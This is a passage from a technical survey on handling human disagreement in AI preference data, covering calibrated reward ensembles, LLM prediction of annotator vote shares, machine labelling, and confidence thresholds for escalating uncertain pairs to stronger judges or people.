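Another way to represent disagreement is to train several reward functions, each with its own consistent taste. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* gives each function a weight and adds up the weights of those that score A above B. The total is the predicted share of people who prefer A. The set is pairwise calibrated if these predictions match the real shares, and the researchers measure the error as

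error = average over pairs of (predicted share − true share)².

If a vote splits 60–40 in favor of A, five equally weighted reward functions match it exactly when three of them prefer A. A single reward function used only to pick winners must predict either 100% or 0% for A, so its squared error on that pair is at least 0.16.

The number of functions can be small. If a developer could draw k people at random and copy their preferences, the expected squared error on a pair where a share p of people prefer the first response would be p(1 − p)/k, which is never more than 1/(4k). So some set of 25 functions has an average squared error of 0.01 or less, or a typical miss of at most ten percentage points. Finding a good set is hard. The researchers prove that even with a single prompt and exact vote shares for every pair of responses, no efficient algorithm can always find a perfectly calibrated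 set unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. They therefore build the set one function at a time, training each new one on the errors that remain.

In the experiments, the resulting sets had a lower error than the best possible single function that only picks winners. This is a weak test of vote prediction, because an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can also predict a split such as 60% to 40%. The set's advantage is that each member applies the same preferences to every pair. If one member always favours brevity and another always favours detail, a developer can train a separate language model on each, then let users choose between the models or show them several answers.

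These tastes need not belong to any real group of people. Suppose there are three responses and every pair splits 50–50. Half of the population might rank them A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, or half might rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. Both populations produce the same votes on all three pairs, but A is the favourite of half the people in the first and of nobody in the second. Since infinitely many populations can fit the same shares, the researchers aim only to find one that fits. A developer would need to know which votes came from the same person to recover the real groups, and preference datasets often omit this.

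The method also represents indifference as disagreement. It assumes that no function gives two responses equal scores, so if everybody is indifferent between A and B, half of the weight must still favour each. A developer who sends evenly split pairs to human raters would then pay for votes on pairs where nobody has a preference.

The measured error is hard to interpret when there are few raters. If four people vote on each pair, random variation in who votes adds an average of p(1 − p)/4 to the squared error, where p is the share of all raters who would prefer a given response. On evenly divided pairs, that is 0.0625, so even perfect predictions would appear to miss by 25 percentage points, the square root of that figure. Comparisons between models remain fair because the same amount is added for every model tested on those pairs.

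Matching the crowd could also bring in functions with extreme views. The researchers prove that a developer can remove these outliers without losing all of the calibration, but their guarantee is weak when people are divided. They count a function as an outlier if its disagreement with the population exceeds a limit, which they set by multiplying the lowest disagreement any function can achieve. If even the best function disagrees with a random person 20% of the time, a multiplier of five puts the limit at 100%, and no function counts as an outlier. If the best function disagrees only 5% of the time and the original error is 0.0001, the same multiplier puts the limit at 31%, and the guarantee allows the error to rise to 0.068 after outliers are removed.

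### Divided people or an uncertain model

A reward model may also predict a wide distribution because it has seen few similar responses. The OPRM paper treats the variance as a measure of the model's confidence and separate peaks as disagreement among annotators, but nothing in the training distinguishes low confidence from disagreement.

The model's confidence was tested on RewardBench using the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share that are correct. If the model gives "good" a 70% probability for 100 responses, about 70 of them should be good. The error was 26.7% for the original language model, 10.6% for OPRM and 5.2% for the version with quality labels. The correct grades came from GPT-4o and human checks, with one grade per response. OPRM's confidence is therefore a fairly good guide to how often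 it will be wrong on such items, which is useful for catching machine errors. However, a model could do well on this test without predicting what share of people would call a particular response good.

A developer could train several copies of the reward model, as with image classifiers, and treat differences between their predictions as a sign of missing knowledge. If the copies all predict an even split, it is more likely that human raters disagree than that the models lack knowledge. This works only for models trained on real shares of human votes, and copies trained on the same data can still make the same mistake.

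The distinction affects both which labels go to people and how a language model learns from the scores. The OPRM researchers suggest subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from each response's mean score. Fang and colleagues tested a similar rule, which replaces the mean with a low quantile of the bell curve. At the tenth percentile, the reward is the mean minus 1.28 standard deviations. A response with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2 gets 3.4, and one with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 gets 4.4, so the rule selects the second response despite its lower mean.

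When they used such rewards to pick the best of up to 64 responses, lower quantiles led to better choices. Using a low quantile is ordinary caution if σ reflects gaps in what the model has learned, but if σ reflects differences in people's taste, it favours responses that nobody minds over those that many people love and some dislike. The experiment could not detect this drawback because the final judge was another reward model, which gave each response a single score.

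## Can language models predict which items people disagree on?

A general language model is trained on many arguments between people, so it might predict how a group would vote without training on repeated human ratings. According to *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026), relatively little work tries to predict disagreement directly from a text. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tried this for preference labels and four other kinds of judgment.

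### Three ways to predict a vote

The researchers used human judgments of hate speech in posts from the social network Gab, of positive, negative and ambiguous emotions in Reddit comments, and of paired chatbot responses from HelpSteer2. They treated each judgment as a yes-or-no vote and kept only items with at least four votes. For each of the five tasks, they drew 1,000 items at random and a separate set of 200 contested items, on which at least a third of the votes went to the minority answer.

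The researchers got predictions in three ways. For a stated probability, they asked a language model what share of annotators would say yes. For repeated sampling, they asked it ten times which answer most annotators would give and counted the replies. They also fine-tuned two small networks, ModernBERT and DeBERTa, on human vote shares for 2,000 items per task (1,250 for HelpSteer2).

The language models had from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. Some were ordinary chat models, which either answered immediately or wrote out their reasoning first (chain of thought). The others were DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models trained to imitate it. DeepSeek trained R1 to reason at length using problems, such as mathematics, whose answers a program can check.

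### Why one measure is not enough

If a share p of people say yes, the variance of their votes is p(1 − p), which is 0 when they all agree and 0.25 when they split evenly. Ni and colleagues' first measure is the correlation, across items, between this variance and the same quantity calculated from the predicted share p̂:

variance correlation = Corr( p(1 − p), p̂(1 − p̂) ).

A score that compares predicted and actual variance is high when the model predicts close votes on the items that divide people, but it ignores which side people take. If 20% of people say yes and the model predicts 80%, both variances are 0.16, so the model gets the variance exactly right while predicting the wrong majority. For a developer who automates labels, a more serious error is a prediction of 95% when the true share is 5%. The low variance would make the item look like one people agree on, and the system would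 accept a label that nearly everyone rejects.

The second measure catches this, because it is the average distance between the predicted and actual shares:

average error = average of |p − p̂|.

Average error alone can give a better score to a model that ranks items badly. Suppose 33% of people say yes to one item and 40% to another. Predictions of 40% and 33% miss by 7 points on average but reverse the order of the two items. Predictions of 15% and 40% miss by 9 points on average but correctly show that the second item is more contested.

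Small panels limit how high the correlation can go. If every population share from 0 to 100% is equally common and four random people vote on each item, even a model that predicted every share exactly would reach only 0.53. With five votes, it would reach 0.60.

### What the models predicted

Asking a model to state a probability beat sampling its answer repeatedly in 95% of 120 matched comparisons on variance correlation and in 92.5% on average error. Sampling was usually better at identifying the majority answer, and stated probabilities did better in only 28% of those comparisons. Part of this difference comes from the sampling prompt, which asks for the majority answer. If 60% of people would say yes, a model that predicts this correctly should answer yes all ten times, which gives a predicted share of 100%. On contested hate-speech posts, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model using chain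 of thought missed the vote share by 18 points when it stated a probability and by 43 points when the researchers counted its repeated answers.

The table shows variance correlations on the random items. The last column gives the best result for each task across all the models and prompts that produced stated probabilities, so it somewhat overstates how well the language models do.

| Task | ModernBERT, fine-tuned | DeBERTa, fine-tuned | Best stated probability |
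|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Positive emotion | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Negative emotion | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| HelpSteer2 preferences | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.23 |

On four tasks, a small network trained on about 2,000 sets of human votes did better than language models hundreds of times its size. On preferences, the small networks learned almost nothing about which pairs people disagree on, perhaps because 1,250 examples are too few for comparing two long responses. The language models' best correlation, 0.23, is also weak. It is close to that of the rating-distribution model Zhang and colleagues tested, whose AUROC of 0.65 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.19 with 15% of pairs contested and normally distributed scores. This comparison is rough because the two tests define disagreement differently.

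Adding five example items with their vote shares to the prompt made preference predictions worse in most comparisons. Larger models generally made better predictions, but size improved predictions of the majority answer more than predictions of disagreement.

### Whether reasoning helps

Chain of thought brought ordinary chat models' predictions closer to the vote shares in 72% of comparisons on random items and 70% on contested ones. On contested items, models trained for long reasoning predicted the vote shares better than ordinary models in only 18% of 50 comparisons. Making the long-reasoning models continue, by replacing the end of their reasoning with "Wait", rarely made a significant difference.

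The result on contested items is less informative than it looks, because the minority share there is always between a third and a half. A program that always answered 50% would miss by at most 17 points. On contested HelpSteer2 pairs, without examples in the prompt, ordinary models missed by an average of 27 points when they answered immediately and 20 points when they used chain of thought, while reasoning-trained models missed by 24 points. All three did worse than the program would, even though it uses no information about the pair. ModernBERT missed by only 9 points on these pairs, but its variance correlation on random pairs was zero, so it had probably learned to predict a fairly even split for everything.

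A developer choosing which items to send to people needs a model that can tell contested items from clear ones, so the random sample is the more relevant test. On that sample, reasoning-trained models did better in 40% of comparisons on variance correlation, which was not a statistically significant difference, and came closer to the vote shares in 62%. The evidence that reasoning training makes models worse at choosing items for people is therefore weak. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, likewise calls, in its list of open problems, the results on reasoning mixed.

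Reasoning training seems to make models expect more agreement. Ni and colleagues read 40 hate-speech posts on which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and the ordinary chat model DeepSeek-V3 made very different predictions, and V3 predicted the more divided vote for 87.5% of them. R1 tended to assume that everyone would apply the labelling guidelines the same way, while V3 more often considered how people from different backgrounds might react. A developer who uses human raters for every item with a predicted minority vote above, say, 30% would probably send them fewer items with R1 than with V3.

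Better confidence scores would not reveal which items people disagree on. Ni and colleagues point out that a model can correctly assign high confidence to the majority label even when two in five people disagree with it.

### One model's samples and a crowd's answers

A model can give different answers to the same prompt, but it draws them all from one set of learned probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely word. Repeated sampling therefore differs from polling a crowd, where answers vary because people differ in their values, backgrounds and readings of a text.

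Suppose a model answers yes or no in a single word, with a 98% chance of yes on one item and an 88% chance on another. Doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 halves the log odds, which lowers these chances to 88% and 73%. Both items now look more contested, but the second still looks more contested than the first. With two possible answers, any temperature above zero keeps items in the same order. Raising the temperature can therefore make a model's answers as varied as a crowd's without making the model better at predicting which items people disagree on.

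Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, tested this on 2,000 Reddit comments that three to five people had each labelled with one or more of 28 emotion categories. They collected 40 answers per comment from each of four language models, ten at each of four temperatures. They correlated the entropy of each model's answers with the entropy of the human labels. The correlations ranged from 0.20 to 0.24. RoBERTa, a much smaller model trained on human labels from the same dataset, reached 0.47.

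Raising GPT-5.4-mini's temperature from 0 to 1 brought its distribution of answers slightly closer to the human one, but the correlation stayed at about 0.21. The other three models' correlations rose from 0.11–0.16 to about the same level. Some randomness therefore helps reveal what a model has learned, but adding more does not make its samples vary the way different people's answers do. Inoshita and colleagues call sampling and human disagreement "conceptually distinct phenomena" and use the samples only to estimate the model's own distribution.

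Disagreement between different models may be a better predictor of human disagreement, since the models are trained differently and tend to disagree on the same texts as human coders. Some of this shared disagreement comes from unclear instructions, which a developer can fix by rewriting the question. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, clarifying a vague codebook increased agreement both among people and between people and models. A developer can also prompt one model to imitate several annotators and use their agreement as a confidence score, but the simulated annotators will all tend to miss what that model misses.

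### Good classifiers from machine labels

Despite these weak predictions, machine labels can work well as training data on divisive questions, as Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) found in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* They collected German TikTok comments on political parties' videos and trained classifiers to detect hostility toward immigrants. Crowdworkers judged whether each comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. A comment counted as hostile if both answers were yes. GPT-5.2 answered the same two questions.

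The human training set had 3,800 comments, each labelled by one person, and cost $316. GPT-5.2 labelled 24,774 comments for $28. The researchers fine-tuned four small language models on each set and tested them on comments that three to six people had labelled. They scored the classifiers by macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and gives the rare hostile comments as much weight as the others.

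| Network | Human labels, majority score | Machine labels, majority score | Human labels, soft score | Machine labels, soft score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| german-bert | 0.740 | 0.718 | 0.613 | 0.601 |
| ModernGBERT | 0.726 | 0.771 | 0.600 | 0.632 |
| gbert-base | 0.735 | 0.759 | 0.614 | 0.628 |
| xlm-r-base | 0.725 | 0.752 | 0.617 | 0.620 |

Three of the four networks did better when trained on machine labels than on human labels. Much of this advantage came from having more labels, because when GPT-5.2 labelled only 3,800 comments, three networks did almost equally well with either kind of label and only ModernGBERT did better with machine labels. Classifiers trained on labels from Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, did about as well as those trained on human labels.

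The soft score replaces the majority label with an estimate of the share of people who would call the comment hostile. If k of N annotators called it hostile, the estimate is (k + 1)/(N + 2), the expected share under a uniform prior. Four of six annotators called the comment "the AfD is against criminal Ukrainians" hostile, so its estimate is 5/8, or 0.625. A classifier that flags it gets 0.625 of a correct detection and 0.375 of a false alarm.

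The soft score compares a classifier's yes-or-no answer with a label distribution, so it doesn't measure whether the classifier can predict that distribution. A classifier that always chose the majority answer would score well even if it couldn't identify which comments were contested. The TikTok result is therefore compatible with the low correlations that Ni and colleagues found.

GPT-5.2 matched the human majority on 84% of the test comments, and a network can also learn the general pattern from thousands of labels this accurate if the errors are not all in the same direction. But two sets of labels can have similar totals and still differ on many individual comments. Among 38 comments about Islam, people called 66% hostile and GPT-5.2 called 63% hostile, but they agreed on only half of the comments, compared with the roughly 54% expected if labels had been assigned at random at those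 two rates.

Each human training label came from one person, so these labels were not distributions either. The experiment therefore doesn't show how machine labels would compare with several votes per comment. Hakimi and colleagues also used GPT-5.2, with a different prompt, to help choose which comments people labelled, so the test set is not fully independent of the model.

For routing, the classifiers' confidence matters more than their scores. Classifiers trained on human labels made 2% to 14% of their mistakes with confidence above 90%. The range was 11% to 30% for those trained on GPT-5.2's labels and 21% to 39% for those trained on Qwen3.5's. A developer who reviews only low-confidence predictions would therefore miss a larger share of the mistakes if the classifier was trained on a model's labels. One possible reason is that different people label similar contested comments differently,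 which makes a classifier trained on their labels less confident, whereas one model labels them more consistently. The larger training set could also have contributed.

### Keeping the probabilities

Sometimes a developer needs an accurate total, such as how often people prefer one chatbot to another, rather than a correct label for every item. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) studied how to estimate such totals by combining machine labels with a small human sample. They asked three language models for the probability of each category, then compared keeping those probabilities with keeping only the most likely category as a hard label.

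For each text, their method calculates

corrected value = g + (S/π)(Y − g),

where g is the model's output for a category, Y is 1 if the human label is that category and 0 otherwise, S is 1 if the text is in the human sample and 0 otherwise, and π is the chance of selecting it. Suppose the model's average for all texts is 40%, and on a random sample the human average is 6 points below the model's. The corrected estimate is 34%. The correction removes the model's bias on average, however poor its predictions are, but better predictions leave smaller gaps and make the estimate more precise.

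Using probabilities instead of hard labels can reduce these gaps. For example, half the texts might have a 60% chance of a human yes and the other half a 40% chance. If the model estimates these chances correctly, the variance of Y − g is 0.40 with hard labels of 1 and 0, but 0.24 with the probabilities. The developer then needs 40% fewer human labels for the same precision.

Real savings were smaller when Wang and Li tested three models on three datasets. They estimated how categories varied between groups of texts, such as how the share of opinionated sentences differed between left-leaning and centrist news outlets. When they used the model's output directly in the formula, probabilities reduced the error by 3% to 21% compared with hard labels. When they first trained a small model on the human labels to improve g, the reduction was 0.6% to 4%. With this second method, probabilities reduced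 the number of human labels needed by about 6% to 12% for news sentences, 7% to 11% for reports of protests, and 0% to 6% for hate speech.

Probabilities gave better estimates in all nine combinations of model and dataset with either correction, but in only five without human labels. Wang and Li therefore present the probabilities as a supplement to human judgments rather than a replacement.

Their data also show how much the meaning of a probability depends on the model. When a model labelled a news sentence factual or opinionated, a higher probability generally went with a larger share of human votes for that label. For sentences it labelled as a mixture of the two, there was no clear trend. If a developer automated the hate-speech labels whenever a model put at least 95% on one answer, they would automate 88% of them with GPT-5.6 Luna, 52% with Qwen3-32B and only 6% with Claude Sonnet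 5.

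## Trust or Escalate: setting a confidence threshold with a guarantee

Models that report 95% confidence differ in how often they are right, so a developer needs human labels to choose a confidence threshold. The lowest threshold that meets the accuracy target on those labels may have met it by luck. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) adds a statistical test that makes such luck rare.

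### From a cheap judge to a person

Their system uses several LLM judges, ordered from cheapest to most expensive. In the main experiments these are Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo. Each pair of responses goes through the following steps:

1. The cheapest judge picks the better response, and the system estimates how likely people are to agree.
2. If this confidence reaches the judge's threshold, the system accepts the label.
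3. Otherwise, the next judge starts afresh, with its own threshold.
4. If the last judge also falls short, the system abstains.

Jung and colleagues leave the abstentions unlabelled. A developer could send those pairs to people.

The user sets two numbers. The risk target, α, is the highest acceptable rate of disagreement between accepted labels and human ones. The error level, δ, is the acceptable chance of ending up with a threshold that misses the target. The guarantee is that

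P(judge agrees with people, given that its confidence reaches the threshold) ≥ 1 − α,

with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose both numbers are 10% and 100 developers each draw their own calibration set. About 90 or more of them should get a threshold at which accepted labels match people's at least 90% of the time.

### Testing from the strictest threshold down

To test a threshold, the developer takes the n calibration pairs that reach it and counts the k pairs on which the judge disagrees with people. The observed rate k/n may be low by chance, so the test uses an upper bound:

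bound = the largest rate R for which P(Binomial(n, R) ≤ k) ≥ δ.

The threshold passes if the bound is no higher than α.

Suppose 200 pairs reach the threshold and the judge disagrees with people on 12 of them, or 6%. If the true rate were 10%, 12 or fewer disagreements would occur only about 3% of the time. The bound is about 8.8%, below the 10% target, so the threshold passes. With 15 disagreements, the observed rate of 7.5% is still below the target, but a true rate of 10% would produce 15 or fewer disagreements about 14% of the time, which is too often for a 10% error level. The bound is about 10.5%, so the threshold fails. With 200 pairs, the threshold can pass with at most 14 disagreements.

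The developer tests a list of thresholds fixed in advance, from strictest to loosest, and stops at the first failure. The system uses the last threshold that passed. Testing many thresholds would normally raise the chance of choosing one that is too loose, but testing them in this order does not. The developer can choose a threshold that is too loose only if the strictest of the too-loose thresholds passes, and the chance of that is at most 10%.

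The test needs enough calibration pairs at the strictest threshold, where the search starts. If only five pairs reach it, the bound is 37% even when the judge gets all five right, so the search ends there. At these settings, a threshold can pass only if at least 22 pairs reach it. With three judges, Jung and colleagues calibrate each judge on the pairs that earlier judges left and divide the error level by three, which raises the minimum to 33 pairs per judge.

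### Simulated annotators

The guarantee doesn't require good confidence estimates, but poor ones make the system abstain more often. Jung and colleagues found that GPT-4-turbo was overconfident, both when they used the probability it gave its answer and when they asked it to state its confidence. Their alternative imitates a panel of raters. They show the judge five examples of one annotator's choices and ask it to predict that annotator's verdict on the new pair. They repeat this for five annotators and average the probabilities:

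confidence = the larger of the average probability for A and the average probability for B.

If the five prompts give A probabilities of 95%, 90%, 85%, 40% and 30%, the confidence is 68%.

On AlpacaEval, a collection of chatbot responses to instructions, this reduced GPT-4-turbo's expected calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095. The judge's agreement with people rose only slightly, from 72.4% to 73.4%.

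Despite the name "simulated annotators", most of the improvement seems to come from averaging over several different prompts rather than from imitating different people's tastes. When the researchers gave the example pairs random labels, the error still fell to 0.113, about 85% of the full improvement. On TL;DR, a dataset of human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, random labels produced about three-quarters of the full improvement.

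### Results on summaries and chatbot responses

Jung and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times, drawing 500 calibration pairs at random for each run. The target was 90% agreement on TL;DR and 85% on Chatbot Arena, where users compare two chatbots' responses. In the table, "success" is the share of runs in which accepted labels met the target on the test pairs.

| Method | TL;DR coverage | TL;DR success | Arena coverage | Arena success |
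|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo labels everything | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, confidence cut-off equal to the target | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4-turbo, loosest threshold that met the target on calibration pairs | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Three judges with the binomial test | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

A threshold chosen only by its observed rate of agreement with human raters misses the target about half the time. On TL;DR, the full system met the target nearly twice as often, with coverage only two percentage points lower.

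On Chatbot Arena, GPT-4-turbo supplied 17.5% of the accepted labels. At a lower target of 80%, which GPT-4 rarely reached when it labelled every pair, the system covered 79.1% of pairs. At the 85% target, simulating five annotators cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every pair. Simulating one annotator reduced the cost to 0.66 times that of asking GPT-4, and coverage fell only to 60.9%.

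With an 85% target, a developer with 100,000 pairs like those in Chatbot Arena would need people to label about 36,800 of them, plus the 500 for calibration. Harder data would require more human labels. On Auto-J, a benchmark that also allows ties, the system covered only 42.6% of pairs at an 80% target.

### Newer judges and looser guarantees

These judges are now several generations old. In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) repeated the method with newer open-weight models and an 85% target. With an error level of 10%, about 90% of runs should have met that target.

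| Dataset | Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-72B, GPT-OSS-120B | Mistral-7B, Llama3-70B, GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 90.8% | 72.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 90.2% | 74.0% |
| TL;DR | 73.6% | 59.0% |
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness and harmlessness) | 46.9% | 37.0% |

Jin and colleagues attribute the failures to an assumption that agreement rises steadily with confidence, and they show cases where it doesn't. This explanation is doubtful because the argument for testing from the strictest threshold down works even if confidence is a poor guide to agreement. Coverage should fall, but the guarantee should still hold. Small test sets add noise to the measured success rate, but that can't explain every result. When the researchers used the judges' own probabilities as confidence on HH-RLHF, the first group of judges accepted 58.6% of pairs and met the target in none of 1,000 runs. They split the same data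 at random each time, so a difference in how they ran the test seems a more likely cause. Until someone finds the cause, developers should check accepted labels against a fresh sample of human labels.

Their own version trains a small network to rank pairs by how likely the judge is to agree with people. It raised the success rate in every case, but only to 51.6% and 42.8% on HH-RLHF. It also needs about 3,000 extra training examples per dataset and up to 155 prompts for each new pair.

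Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, object that binomial bounds reject too many usable labels. Their method promises only that the error rate among accepted labels will be at most α on average over possible calibration sets. A threshold passes if

disagreements ≤ α × accepted pairs − 1.

With α = 10%, this allows more disagreements than the binomial test does at a 10% error level:

| Accepted calibration pairs | Most disagreements, binomial test | Most disagreements, SCOPE |
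|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0 | 1 |
| 50 | 1 | 4 |
| 100 | 5 | 9 |
| 200 | 14 | 19 |

In their tests, the average error was 9.7% to 9.9%. Because this is so close to the 10% limit, many individual calibration sets probably led to error rates above it. A developer who calibrates once, for one large dataset, has more reason to want the stricter guarantee than someone who recalibrates every week.

SCOPE also measures confidence with two calls to the judge, instead of the five that simulated annotators take. It shows the judge the responses in both orders and averages the two probabilities. If the judge gives response A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first and 40% when it comes second, the average is 65%, and the pair counts as uncertain. Badshah and colleagues found that this measure ranked uncertain pairs better than simulated annotators did.

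Other recent papers handle uncertain cases differently. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) keeps a binomial guarantee but applies a second kind of evaluation to uncertain cases before abstaining. It leaves subjective judgments for future research. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) sends uncertain cases to human evaluation.

### Agreement with a majority or with one person

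The guarantee is for agreement with whatever labels are in the calibration set. TL;DR has several votes per pair, and Jung and colleagues used the majority vote as the label. Chatbot Arena has only one vote per pair, so that vote is the label.

Calibrating the threshold on majority labels or on individual votes affects which pairs reach human raters. Suppose 60% of the population prefers A, and the judge always picks A on such pairs. The judge is always right when measured against the population's majority, so the system can accept its labels even though 40% of people disagree. Against one randomly chosen vote, it is right only 60% of the time, so the system can accept few such pairs and still meet a 90% target. Calibrating on individual votes suits a developer who wants human raters to see the pairs that people disagree on, while majority labels suit one who only wants to catch machine errors.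 *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* found that pooled labels can also make the judge look better than it is.

To see whether people disagreed about the pairs on which the AI judges abstained, Jung and colleagues collected three to five votes on each of 600 Chatbot Arena pairs. On average, 81.5% of raters sided with the majority on abstained pairs and 90.2% on accepted ones. Small panels inflate these figures, but if four people rated every pair, populations split 80–20 and 90–10 would produce almost exactly these averages. The abstained pairs were more contested, but most people still agreed about them, and many were probably just hard for the AI judges.

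### How an average hides a failing topic

The guarantee is also an average over all accepted pairs. Return to the 200 calibration pairs with 12 disagreements, and suppose that 15 of them concern religion:

| Topic | Accepted pairs | Disagreements | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 15 | 6 | 60% |
| Everything else | 185 | 6 | 97% |
| Total | 200 | 12 | 94% |

The threshold passes, so the system will keep accepting labels about religion that are wrong 40% of the time. Overall agreement can also hide poor agreement with a group of people. If 80% of the votes come from one country and the judge matches them 97.5% of the time, overall agreement is 90% even if the judge matches the remaining votes only 60% of the time.

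A developer could test each topic or group separately, but 15 pairs are too few, because even with no disagreements the bound on the disagreement rate would be 14%. Separate guarantees need a larger calibration set or deliberate sampling of small groups, and the developer has to know in advance which groups matter.

In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) found a case of this problem with current models. Their first judge is JEV, a commercial service that returns a probability for each label and writes no text. It costs about $0.04 per 1,000 judgments, compared with $12 for GPT-6 Astra. In one test, they passed the pairs JEV was uncertain about to GPT-5.6 Sol, using a threshold that had lowered accuracy by no more than two points on 96 pairs. On 1,610 new pairs, the combination was about 0.1 points less accurate than GPT-5.6 Sol alone. It was 0.8 points more accurate on RewardBench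 but 4.8 points less accurate on JudgeBench, which tests harder questions of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. Only 270 of the pairs came from JudgeBench, so the loss there barely showed in the overall result.

They then chose thresholds using a lower confidence bound on the change in accuracy. With about 100 labels, this reduced the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45% to about 5%, and to below 1% when each type of task had its own threshold. In a live test on two new sets of questions, the rule sent 74% of 570 pairs to GPT-6 Astra. The combination matched that model's accuracy of 90.2% and cost a quarter less. These tasks have correct answers, so the test shows how to catch machine errors but provides little evidence about cases where people disagree.

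The calibration pairs must also resemble the pairs that the system will label later. Jung and colleagues calibrated on some chatbots' responses and tested on others', and more than 90% of runs still met the target at every level they tried. A change in style can be more damaging. Among the pairs that JEV was at least 90% confident about, it was wrong on 1.5% when the better response was more elaborate and 7.9% when the worse response was. As a language model learns to write at greater length, a calibration set of older responses could miss such a change.

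### Limiting errors in the whole dataset

Often a developer wants to know how many labels in the finished dataset are wrong, whether they came from a machine or a person. Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, guarantee that

wrong labels / all labels ≤ ε,

with a chosen probability, such as 95%. They count every human label as correct.

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs and ε is 5%, which permits 500 errors. If a machine labels 4,000 pairs, 12.5% of its labels may be wrong, compared with only 5.6% if it labels 9,000. A 10% limit on errors among accepted labels, as in Trust or Escalate, would permit about 400 errors in 4,000 labels and 900 in 9,000.

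To find the threshold, the developer first buys human labels for a random sample. For each level of uncertainty, they use the sample to compute an upper bound on the share of the whole dataset that is at or below that level and has a wrong AI label. People then label every item at or above the first level where the bound exceeds ε. Raising the level can only add errors, so the developer can check every level without correcting for multiple tests.

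Candès and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o's labels, a 5% limit and 95% probability. People no longer had to provide 14% of the labels for the political bias of news articles, 18% for misinformation and 28% for headlines' stance on global warming. When they trained a router to choose between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for each article, the share for political bias rose to 42%.

A dataset can have a low overall error rate even when many of its machine labels are wrong. On the same articles, a simple rule that accepted GPT-4o's label whenever its stated uncertainty was below 10% automated 17.8% of the dataset and left errors in 2.95% of the dataset. That is within the 5% limit, yet about one in six machine labels was wrong. This may be acceptable if the errors are scattered through the training data, but not if most of them concern one topic. For developers who plan to use the machine labels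 without the human ones, *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that limits the expected share of errors among accepted machine labels only.

Candès and colleagues also consider a model that is overconfident about one group of items and underconfident about another. They use a small sample of human labels to correct the uncertainty scores within each group. Applying this correction to five groups of news sources raised the saving on political bias from 13.7% to 16.7%. The 5% limit still applies only to the dataset as a whole.

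This method has the advantage of certifying the particular dataset that the developer sampled, so it needs no assumption about future pairs. It also treats human labels as correct, which is harder to defend for preferences. On a contested pair, one person's vote may go against the majority, and the guarantee still doesn't count that vote as an error.

### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger model

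A developer can also escalate from a reward model to an LLM judge instead of a person. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 6,766 human-labelled pairs and sent its uncertain cases to DeepSeek-R1. Their model processes both responses together and produces two numbers. The first is the predicted log odds that people prefer response A to response B, which is near zero when the model predicts an even split. The second measures how far the pair is from the training data. They use only the second to decide which pairs to escalate, because a stronger judge may know more about unfamiliar pairs but can't remove disagreement between people.

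The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench, which tests whether a model can spot subtle errors and ignore differences in style.

| Pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Most uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| All | 88.1% | 88.1% |

Choosing pairs by uncertainty clearly beats choosing at random, although most of the improvement comes from DeepSeek-R1's greater skill. The effect on the finished language model was smaller. When the judge handled about 18% of comparisons during training, the model won 29.8% of its comparisons on the Arena-Hard benchmark if the judge's pairs were chosen by uncertainty and 28.5% if they were chosen at random. Without the judge, it won 28.1%. Xu and colleagues set their thresholds by hand and offer no guarantee about the error rate.

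Escalating from one model to another works best when they make different mistakes. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 Astra was right on 60 of the 75 pairs that JEV got wrong. Escalating every pair to GPT-6 Astra would still leave the other 15 wrong, though a person might catch some of them.

A stronger judge may also hide disagreement among human raters. Xu and colleagues' system treats a verdict for either response as a near-certain preference, and only a tie as an even chance. If DeepSeek-R1 returns ties as rarely as the judge that Zhang and colleagues tested, sending it a pair that raters disagree on would usually replace an uncertain prediction with a confident one. Xu and colleagues suggest that future systems could send the most uncertain pairs to human annotators, whose labels would also add kinds of responses that the training data lacks.

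## RLTHF and Skywork-Reward-V2: using people to correct machine labels

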